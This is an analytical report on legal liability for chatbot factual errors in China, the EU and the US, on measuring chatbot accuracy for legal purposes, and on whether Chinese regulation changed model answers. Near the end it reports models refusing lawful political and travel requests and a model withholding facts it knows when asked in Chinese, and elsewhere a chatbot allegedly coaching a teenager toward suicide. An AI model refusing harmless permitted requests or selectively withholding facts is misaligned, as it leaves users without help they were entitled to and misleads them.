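A provider must also warn users clearly that answers may be wrong. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and prominently on the chat screen. Xinhua quotes one that told users to treat the content as reference material and check it carefully. A general notice like this would not always be enough, because the court expects a specific, timely warning when a question concerns someone's safety or property. Google's notice did not protect it in the Munich defamation case. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) quotes that notice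 as "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses".

Finally, a provider must use the industry's standard measures to make answers more accurate. This is a duty of conduct, and the company met it by showing that it used retrieval and had completed its filing. Song and Wang explain that the service has to be about as reliable as the market average. That may be a low standard, since Xinhua cites a February 2025 report by a Tsinghua University team in which several popular models had hallucination rates above 19% on a factual test.

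The required standard should rise as models improve. The published accounts contain no mention of a test of how much retrieval reduced this chatbot's errors. Judge Xiao of the Hangzhou court told Xinhua that the measures should be ones that have proved effective, so a future claimant could ask for the chatbot's error rates with and without those measures.

The court would require services for healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship to meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users.

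Mr Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He said he had missed his chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim, but he offered no evidence of these losses. The court also found that the false information about the campus had not materially affected his decisions. Neither side appealed, and other Chinese courts do not have to follow the ruling.

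A Chinese court has treated software in a car more strictly. In *Product Liability and Safety*, Dai, Li and Yuan (2026) describe the case of a driver who bought an electric car because of its advertised automatic braking. The manual warned that the system could not replace the driver, but the court found it less safe than consumers could reasonably expect.

### What the EU's Product Liability Directive covers

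The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product even when it runs in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. A chatbot launched in 2023 may later come under the new rules, because substantially modifying it, including through an update, can make it a new product. In general, the change has to create a new danger or increase the risk, so an update that only reduces errors might not count.

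The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction of private data. Hospital bills and lost wages count if they result from such harm, but financial loss alone does not. Only people, not companies, can claim, and a provider's terms of use cannot limit what it owes them.

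A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Liability is strict, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider can also be liable for defects that appear after launch if it still controls the software. Wagner (2024) notes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that this relaxes the older approach, which judged a product as it was when it went on sale.

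Proving a defect is difficult when the provider has all the test results, so a user with a plausible claim can ask the court to make the provider disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume certain facts unless the provider disproves them:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The provider fails to disclose the evidence | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The product is defective |
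| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and such defects typically cause this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both |

The last rule could matter most for AI. The user can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the model works.

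A provider can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence will rarely work for hallucination, because providers already know about it and warn users.

### Is a wrong answer a defect or just information?

The directive's preamble says that "information" is not a product and gives media files and e-books as examples. It does not say whether a chatbot's answer counts as information.

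The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a similar question under the old directive. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) explains that the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. The printed paper was not defective, so the publisher was not strictly liable. The reader could still bring a claim based on fault if national law allowed it.

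A chatbot's software generates the answer, and its training, search and checks all affect whether the answer is right. A newspaper's paper and ink have no effect on what a columnist writes. This difference counts against any argument by a chatbot provider that its software, too, is just a medium for advice.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) applies the facts of the horseradish case to a social media platform. If the platform merely displays a user's post with "hours" instead of "minutes", the mistake is information and the directive does not apply. If the platform's AI writes a recipe with the wrong time, the institute would hold the platform liable for a defective system. It takes a similar view of an AI that has learned to show only the recipe with the longest time, even though correct versions are available.

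This distinction is sensible. It would also let a provider reduce its risk by quoting a drug's official label word for word instead of letting the model rewrite it.

The directive also excludes most services, so a court would have to decide whether a chatbot is one. In the institute's analogy, a person who decides when to open a chatbot and what to ask is like someone driving their own car, so the chatbot is a product. A tax adviser who uses a chatbot to help a client is like a taxi driver and is providing a service. The institute offers this test tentatively, because the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

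Even if the chatbot is a product, one wrong answer does not prove that it is defective. The institute points out that some software errors are unavoidable and that the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety. National courts will have to decide how often a chatbot can get a dose wrong before it counts as defective.

### The mushroom guide and American law

American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. A federal appeal court rejected their product liability claim against the book's American publisher, holding that product liability law covers a physical book but not the ideas in it, because strict liability could discourage people from sharing ideas. Their negligence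 claim also failed, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

The court distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. A chatbot's answer reads like a page of the guide, but the chatbot is software. Its provider is also less like Putnam, because Putnam had neither written nor edited the book.

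Plaintiffs have recently tried to avoid the problem by suing over an app's design instead of its content. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida judge who declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech also let product liability claims go ahead, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms and their failure to warn users, according to the European Law Institute. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI* allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

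None of these cases involves an ordinary factual error, but the same strategy could work in one that does. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that an American product has a design defect if one of its features creates more risk than benefit. A user could argue that a chatbot has such a defect if it can recommend drug doses without checking them against the official label. The provider would reply that the complaint is really about the chatbot's information, not its design. No American appeal court has decided which view applies to a chatbot's factual errors.

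### A wrong dose under three legal systems

In this fictional example, a man asks a general chatbot for the maximum daily dose of his heart drug. The maximum on the label is 5 mg, but the chatbot's answer is 10 mg. He takes 10 mg a day and is hospitalised. Wherever he sues, he should save the conversation and ask a doctor to explain how the overdose caused his illness.

In China, he would have a stronger case than Mr Liang because he can prove an injury. He could argue that a dangerous dose is prohibited content because it endangers health. If the court agreed, one such answer might be enough to establish fault. If the court treated the dose as merely inaccurate, he could still argue that his question called for a specific safety warning. Song and Wang note that the Hangzhou case did not settle what happens when a hallucination causes actual harm.

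In the EU, he could rely on the new directive if this version of the chatbot reached the market after 9 December 2026. He should ask for the provider's tests of dosage questions and any earlier complaints. If these show that the chatbot often doubles doses, he has a good chance of proving a defect. If it makes this mistake once in 100,000 answers, the result is much harder to predict. The provider could argue that he was careless not to read the label, which might reduce his compensation.

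In the United States, the outcome would depend partly on state law. He would probably claim both that the chatbot was defectively designed and that the provider was negligent. The negligence claim avoids the argument over what counts as a product, but he would have to show that a reasonable company would have checked the dose. It would help his case if the provider could have checked it against official drug labels at little cost.

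### When the user loses only money

Now suppose he reads the label in time. He takes no extra tablets, but he has already bought €300 worth that the pharmacy will not take back.

In China, his position would be much like Mr Liang's, except that he has a receipt. He would have to show that the provider was at fault, and clear warnings and standard accuracy measures would probably defeat his claim.

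The EU directive would not help him, no matter how defective the chatbot was or how much he lost. He would have to use national contract or fault law, which can be unfavourable. German law, for example, does not generally make people liable for bad advice unless they had a contract or some other special duty. The same gap in the directive affects people whose AI agents make bad purchases or investments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear such losses.

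In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to get evidence and prove fault in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want AI liability rules back, while a leading centre-right member argues that the AI Act is enough. But the AI Act does not give the man a right to compensation.

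American product liability law generally excludes purely financial losses too. He could sue for negligent misrepresentation, but many states limit such claims to information supplied for a particular person or a small group. The chatbot's terms of use may also exclude or cap damages.

A user has a better chance when a company's own chatbot gives wrong information about that company's terms. In *Keeping your promises*, Nover describes the Air Canada case, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Customers have good reason to trust an airline's website about its own fares, but little reason to believe a general chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan for finding a mistake.

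## Measuring factual accuracy for a legal test

The man who took a double dose of his heart drug has a much stronger case if he can show how often the chatbot gets doses wrong. Providers also need error rates to show that the steps they take to improve accuracy work or that their advertising is honest. But the law mostly doesn't specify how to measure them. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and lets the provider choose the metric.

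An assessor, who may work for the provider, a regulator or a claimant, has to decide which questions to ask, which version of the product to test, what counts as an error, who marks the answers, how to treat "I don't know" and how many answers to check. Depending on these choices, the same answers can produce an error rate of 6% or 29%.

### Choosing the questions

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions before the US midterms of November 2026. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Many of these errors probably did no harm. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and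 Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, reports that 5.9% of the answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

Across all the voter questions in the same October study, the error rate was only 5.1%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), an AI-written comparison of the press coverage. Both figures can be correct, because the full set also included questions unrelated to logistics. A provider could halve its error rate without changing the model by doubling the length of the test with easy questions that the model answers correctly. A test for legal purposes should therefore give a separate result for each kind of question that could cause harm.

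Assessors can also make a test harder than everyday use. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400 answers from six chatbots in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, their study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. They chose ten states partly because voting rules there had changed recently or faced court challenges, and they warn against reading the results as a national average. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but a regulator who wants the everyday error rate needs a random sample of real conversations, which usually only the provider has.

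The length of the answer also matters, because a guide to a whole ballot contains dozens of statements and so has far more chances to be wrong than a reply about one deadline. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name the congressional district 48% of the time, and ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The assessor has to decide in advance whether to count individual false statements or answers that contain at least one false statement.

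Most tests use one prompt per question, so they miss answers that chatbots give only when people ask follow-up questions. In NPR's own test in New York, all five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, some of which mentioned that the user was in a hurry, four of the five listed candidates to consider.

### Testing the right product

In the study that NPR reported, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's, according to Bot Mutiny. The researchers had collected part of their data through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software use a model directly. A spokesperson for Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers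 against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because a chatbot's website can add instructions, filters and search settings that the API lacks. For example, the company had recently changed Claude's instructions on its own site to improve its replies to people who ask for voting advice. But such an instruction would not obviously correct a wrong date, and one of Claude's errors was to give registration deadlines that were too late for a Michigan congressional district. The nonprofit's comparison is the right way to answer the objection, and publishing the paired answers would let other people check them.

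The assessor should test the interface used by the product in dispute. A patient who sues over an answer on the provider's website needs results from that website. If the dispute is over a chatbot that a clinic built on the API, the assessor should test the API with the clinic's instructions.

In 2024, Meta made much the same objection as Anthropic after experts rated half of the election answers from several models inaccurate. One answer, from Meta's Llama 2, described a nonexistent service that let Californians vote by text message. Meta said that Llama 2 was for developers and that the public would not use it for election questions. However, the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers* points out that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe ran on Llama 2.

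Even on the same interface, the product can change from one week to the next. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of invented software packages, sets a good example by listing the exact version name that each provider's system returned during the test week in April. DeepSeek's system returned only a general alias, which a provider can later point to a different model. The version matters because refusal rates among the study's five models ranged from 1.27% to 31.51%.

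An assessor should record the model version, the date, the search settings and the full text of every answer. In a lawsuit, the version that gave the harmful answer may no longer be available when the assessor starts work. Unless the provider kept that version or its test results, the assessor would have to test its successor, which would provide only weak evidence about the version the claimant used.

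### Deciding what counts as an error

The ISD researchers wrote out a full correct answer to each question about voting rules, using official sources, before they marked any of the chatbots' answers. The correct answer included deadlines, exceptions and any step that a voter had to take. They then sorted the 900 English answers into categories:

- 6% were inaccurate. Meta's Muse Spark, for example, twice gave Election Day as 4 November instead of 3 November.
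- 6% were outdated, such as answers with dates from an earlier election.
- 16% were correct as far as they went but left out something important, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity.

The error rate is thus 6%, 12% or (after rounding) 29%, depending on which categories count as errors. The narrowest definition suits a defamation case, which requires a false statement. But an omission can harm a voter or a patient just as much, for example if a chatbot gives the correct dose of a heart drug but leaves out a dangerous interaction with another drug.

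Broader definitions of failure produce much higher figures. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When the researchers also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

| Source | What counts against the chatbot | Share of answers |
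|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Inaccurate | 6% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Bot Mutiny, citing NPR | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Bot Mutiny, citing NPR | Wrong or outdated | 13.9% |
| Bloomberg | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg | Error, bias or poor sources | 90% |

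Because the questions, dates and products also differed, these figures do not show that one group's chatbots were worse than another's. A lawyer who quotes one of these figures should include the definition used.

### Who marks the answers

Marking answers by hand is slow, so many tests use a language model as the grader. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that four do this. They warn that such graders may sometimes accept a confident wrong guess as correct.

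In the ISD test, a language model compared each answer about voting rules with the correct one and flagged possible problems, and a team of seven analysts made the decision. A model alone marked 600 further answers to leading questions, such as those that assumed voter fraud. Analysts reviewed 5% of its marks and judged them between 92% and 100% accurate.

That is encouraging but far from conclusive, since 5% of 600 is only 30 answers. Even a grader that marked all 30 correctly could have a true error rate of almost 10%:

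*0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05*

A grader's mistakes distort the measured error rate most when the chatbot makes few errors. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 20 are false. The grader catches 18 of the false answers but also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 true ones. It therefore reports 67 errors, more than three times the real number. A provider could lose a contract over this inflated count and would have good grounds to complain.

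The remedy is to have a person check everything the grader flags, which removes the 49 false alarms but doesn't catch the two errors the grader missed. To estimate how many errors it misses, people also have to check a random sample of the answers it passed. The assessor should preferably avoid using the provider's own model as the grader, because a model may well pass a falsehood it would have generated itself.

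### Counting "I don't know"

Suppose an assessor asks two models the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 700 right and 300 wrong. Model B gets 650 right and 100 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 250. Model A has higher raw accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, at 70% compared with 65%. But model B makes only a third as many errors. If a law required at least 70% raw accuracy, only model A would pass.

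Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that avoids this. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs a penalty that depends on a *confidence target*, t:

*penalty = t / (1 − t)*

At a target of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, apparently by mistake.) The two models then score:

*Model A: 700 − 3 × 300 = −200*

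*Model B: 650 − 3 × 100 = 350*

Under this formula, guessing raises a model's expected score only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. At exactly 75%, the expected gain of 0.75 points equals the expected loss of 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 points, so answering scores the same on average as saying "I don't know". Below 75%, the model should abstain.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 70% | 65% |
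| Share of its answers that are right | 70% | 87% |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 400 | 550 |
| Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −200 | 350 |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −2,000 | −250 |

Model B scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than a quarter of a point, so the assessor can rank these two models without finding exactly the right penalty. The penalty matters more for deciding whether a model is good enough. At a target of 0.9, both models score below zero, and a model that answered nothing would beat them. That may be the correct result for questions about drug doses, but it would be unreasonable for a chatbot that recommends films. A regulator should also require a minimum number of right answers, or a provider could pass with a model that never answers.

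Choosing the target for a legal test means deciding how bad an error is. With a target of 0.75, one wrong answer cancels out three right ones. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should ideally reflect the harm errors do in real life, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users. Setting such a penalty is easier for a regulator assessing a tool with a single purpose, such as ranking job applicants, than for the designer of a general benchmark. China's pass marks have no such penalty because they count only the share of acceptable answers.

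Kalai and colleagues also want the instructions to state the target, as some school exams do. Model A might have declined to answer more often if its instructions had said that each error would lose three points. If an assessor applies the penalty only afterwards, the test measures the product's default behaviour, which is what users experience, but it may underestimate what the model could do with better instructions. Running the test at several stated targets would show whether a model becomes more cautious as the penalty for errors increases.

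A simpler approach is to decide beforehand which questions the model should decline. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts both correct answers and correct abstentions as accurate. But one of its tests has 100 questions that the model should always decline, so a model that never answers anything would score 100%. An assessor has to include questions with known answers to detect such a model. In another test with the paper's method, two models declined 10% of the questions they should have answered.

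### Proving that errors are rare

A claimant could show in an afternoon that a chatbot often makes a certain mistake. If it gets one dose in ten wrong, 50 independent questions about doses have more than a 99% chance of exposing at least one error.

Showing that errors are rare is much more expensive. Pieces Technologies, for example, advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. To support such a claim with 95% confidence, an assessor would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors at all. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, a sample of that size would still have a 5% chance of containing none:

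*0.99999³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*

As a rule of thumb, to show that the error rate is below a given level, an assessor needs three divided by that rate in error-free outputs, so 300 for a rate below 1% and 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. If the assessor finds one error, supporting a claimed rate below one in 100,000 would take about 474,000 outputs instead of 300,000.

If a doctor needs five minutes to check a summary, 300,000 summaries take 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. An AI grader can do most of this work, but it has to check more outputs because it misses some errors. A grader that catches 80% of errors must check 375,000 outputs to provide the same assurance. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, doctors must review 3,750 summaries, which takes about 310 hours and is feasible for a company. It is harder to prove that the grader catches 80% of errors, because the assessor can only measure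 this on errors that somebody has already found or planted, and these may be easier to spot.

The calculation also assumes a random sample of independent outputs from an unchanged model. Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each does not count as 300,000 independent checks, because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. The provider cannot combine results from before and after a major update.

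Small samples also make it hard to compare models. In the ISD test, 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers on voting rules were accurate and complete, against 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 150 questions once. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. de la Fuente and colleagues rightly call such differences indicative. This evidence would not justify a hospital paying more for GPT-5.5 than for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both results are clearly better than Muse Spark's 61%.

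### What current benchmarks measure

Developers already publish scores on factuality benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. Reusing these scores costs much less than a new test, so providers will be tempted to offer them as proof of compliance.

SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark, has 4,326 short questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, argues that scoring models on accuracy encourages them to guess. According to the code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, the experiments used SimpleQA to test four leading models under different instructions about when to abstain, and an AI grader marked the answers. SimpleQA is large enough to compare models but far too small to prove that errors are very rare, because even a perfect score would only support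 an error rate below about one in 1,440.

The AA-Omniscience benchmark reports accuracy and guessing separately. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy in spring 2026, with a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered a little under 39% of all the questions wrongly. Anyone who cites a hallucination rate in court should explain what it is a share of.

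Another kind of benchmark tests models on things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which researchers gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, did best, slightly ahead of the full GPT-5. This is a good test of whether a model declines to answer when there is no correct answer, but it includes no real microbes, so it doesn't measure whether the same model can answer correctly about them.

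General benchmarks still influence developers more than these specialised tests do. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, which mostly test mathematics, programming and reasoning, and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit but may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A developer who wants to lead these rankings therefore has a reason to train its model to guess, even if its lawyers would prefer the model to abstain.

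Benchmarks also leave out much of what a court or regulator would want to know. SimpleQA's short questions cannot test whether a chatbot omits an important warning from a long answer. English tests can miss problems in other languages. When ISD repeated its voting questions in Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% to 55%. The drop was larger for Muse Spark (61% to 38%) than for GPT-5.5 (89% to 82%). Public questions can also end up in training data, so a model may have memorised the answers.

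A high score on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot gives correct drug doses or accurate information about Dr Oldewick. The provider should use such scores to choose a model and then test the finished product on the questions its customers ask.

### Can an accuracy score do harm?

Better tests might not solve the whole problem. In *Accuracy paradox*, Li, Yi and Chen (2026) explain that someone who hears that a chatbot is 98% accurate may apply that average to every answer and stop checking, so the remaining errors do more damage. The developer may also make the chatbot sound more confident, which hides its uncertainty.

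This can happen only when the drop in checking outweighs the drop in errors. Suppose that a chatbot gives 100 false answers in every 1,000 and users catch 70 of them, so 30 do damage. The next version gives only 50 false answers, but users trust it more and catch only five, so 45 do damage. If that version had given 20 false answers, with the same level of trust, only 18 would have done damage. The paradox cannot affect people who never checked answers, since they gain from every improvement.

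The evidence for such a large change in behaviour is indirect. Li and colleagues cite research on over-reliance and on persuasion, including a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in 64.4% of cases. Its success at persuading people in a debate does not show that it makes them stop checking facts.

Li and colleagues also fear that accuracy tests narrow the range of views. Assessors need a reference answer for each question and usually take it from prominent, easily found sources. If developers train their models to match these answers, a chatbot may present the dominant opinion as though everyone shared it, an effect they call a "consensus illusion". For example, a chatbot asked who caused the First World War could make only the case against Germany. Every sentence might be true, but the user would not learn that historians disagree. If the reference answer were "Germany",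 a chatbot that described the disagreement would lose marks.

This is a good objection to using a single reference answer for a disputed question. An assessor can largely meet it by including the disagreement in the reference answer. The objection has little force for questions about voting deadlines or whether a doctor still has her licence.

Even so, a flawed metric is arguably better than none. Without tests, hospitals and courts would have to rely on the provider's claims, and nobody would have known how much worse some chatbots are in Spanish. Li and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also want developers to keep improving accuracy.

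A flawed metric can be worse than none. A regulator that required 70% raw accuracy would keep model B off the market and let model A in, so users would get model A's 300 false answers instead of model B's 100. They would be better off with no test and both models on sale. A flawed metric is worth having only if a provider that improves its score also tends to reduce the harm. Raw accuracy fails this condition when it rewards guessing, while separate figures for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions mostly meet it.

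An experiment could measure misplaced trust, which none of those figures does. Researchers could plant false answers in a chatbot, tell some users that it is 80% accurate and others that it is 98% accurate, and count how many of the errors each group notices. If the second group missed far more errors, regulators would have reason to reconsider how providers publish their scores.

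## Judging whether the rules changed the models or only moved the liability

An accuracy score can show that a model makes fewer errors than it used to, but not why. Chatbots have become much more accurate since China issued its Interim Measures in 2023. They have also become much better at programming, which no accuracy law required, so their accuracy might have improved without the rules too.

### What would count as evidence

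A rule can be credited with an improvement in accuracy if developers change their training or testing after it is introduced, models outside its scope do not change in the same way, and customer demand for fewer errors does not explain the change.

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because almost everyone who uses a chatbot wants it to be accurate. Refusals on political subjects are easier to interpret, because few people would choose a chatbot for refusing to discuss the Tiananmen protests. If Chinese models refuse and others don't, customer demand is an unlikely reason.

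China's rules offer a possible natural experiment. Zou and Zhang (2025) note in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the Interim Measures exempt tools that don't serve the public directly. A developer can therefore offer the same model as a public chatbot and as an exempt in-house tool for companies. If errors on ordinary facts fell in the public version but not in the in-house one, the rule would be the likely cause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

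Even that comparison could miss a real effect. Training a large model is expensive, so developers often train one and sell it everywhere, and a rule in one market can change the model's answers in all of them. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect" when the rule comes from the EU. Developers' accounts of why they changed a model are therefore also useful.

### Political answers from Chinese models

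For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, and the others refused at most 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, where it should have been about the same if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more cautious.

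The timing is also very weak evidence that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins may explain why it refused less. They do not claim to have shown that regulation was the cause.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same activity took place in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented country. For example, Kimi, a Chinese model, gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

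The four Chinese models in the main comparison refused 86.1% of the requests about China and 24.0% of the identical foreign ones. But four American models, which have no need to please the Chinese regulator, also refused more often when the setting was China (22.9% against 0.0%). Subtracting the American gap from the Chinese one gives a rough idea of how much is specific to Chinese developers:

*(86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 percentage points*

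Training text probably explains some of what remains. Decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet, and any model that learns from it will pick up the official view. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Russia, where GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused Russian-language questions about political figures. Russia had no filing procedure like China's, so broader political pressure may be enough to produce such refusals.

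Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, however, because at least one Chinese model has evidently learned when to withhold facts it can provide. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that GLM-Z1 gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, including those on Tiananmen, but in Chinese it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

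There is also some direct evidence that regulation changed developers' practices. Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report on a 2025 campaign, after which the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their filters for political and pornographic content. China's national standard, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), requires developers to treat the safety of answers as a primary measure of quality during training. It also suggests that they use their bank of risk questions to improve the model and test it again after each update.

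So Chinese regulation has very likely changed how models answer political questions, although nobody can say by how much. It has probably made some of those answers less accurate. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. By that measure, about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Many of these answers were evasive, but one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

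Tests by the US government support the same conclusion, though the government has an obvious interest in the result. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that in Chinese the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. An earlier NIST evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did.

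Political filters can also block harmless answers. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a popular section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

### Ordinary facts

The published tests do not show that Chinese models are more accurate than others about bridges, drugs and dates. Chinese models should be more accurate if China's accuracy duty worked as well as its political restrictions.

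The broadest comparison is HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025), which scores 37 Chinese and American models on avoiding factual hallucinations. The models had to find facts, spot false ones and notice questions with a contradictory premise. The 14 American models averaged 54 and the 23 Chinese models averaged 41, though the best Chinese model, a version of ByteDance's Doubao, scored 60 and beat nine of the American ones. The full paper by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, says the test used a Chinese-language setting, which should if anything have helped the Chinese models.

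| Source | What the test measured | Chinese models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Refusals on Chinese politics, in Chinese | 10–60% | 0–2.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Refusals to help with political activity in China | 86.1% | 22.9% (US models) |
| HKU Business School | Average factual score (higher is better) | 41 | 54 (US models) |
| *FactNet* (2026) | Wrong answers on 2,000 ordinary facts, in English | 27.8% (Qwen-2.5-72B) | 22.4% (GPT-4o) |
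| *PhantomBench* (2026) | Hallucinations about concepts that do not exist | 9.1% (Qwen 2.5) | 7.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 73.3% (Gemma 3) |

The last two rows come from benchmarks with no political purpose. In *FactNet*, GPT-4o did somewhat better than Qwen, and both refused fewer than 3% of the questions. In *PhantomBench*, Qwen was nearly as reliable as Meta's Llama and far more reliable than Google's Gemma. Which company made a model seems to matter much more than which country the company comes from.

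Two Chinese models released after the national standard took effect in November 2025 show this. Artificial Analysis tested both on its benchmark of factual recall. Its article *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai cut its model's hallucination rate by 56 percentage points from the previous version. The new version declined to answer more often and had the lowest rate of any model then tested. DeepSeek released V4 Pro two months later. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), V4 Pro had a hallucination rate of 94%, meaning that it nearly always guessed when it didn't know an answer.

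China's accuracy duty evidently allowed both high and low hallucination rates. Rates varied just as widely among American developers, who had no such duty. In late 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) measured a hallucination rate of 28% for Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku and a rate more than three times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.

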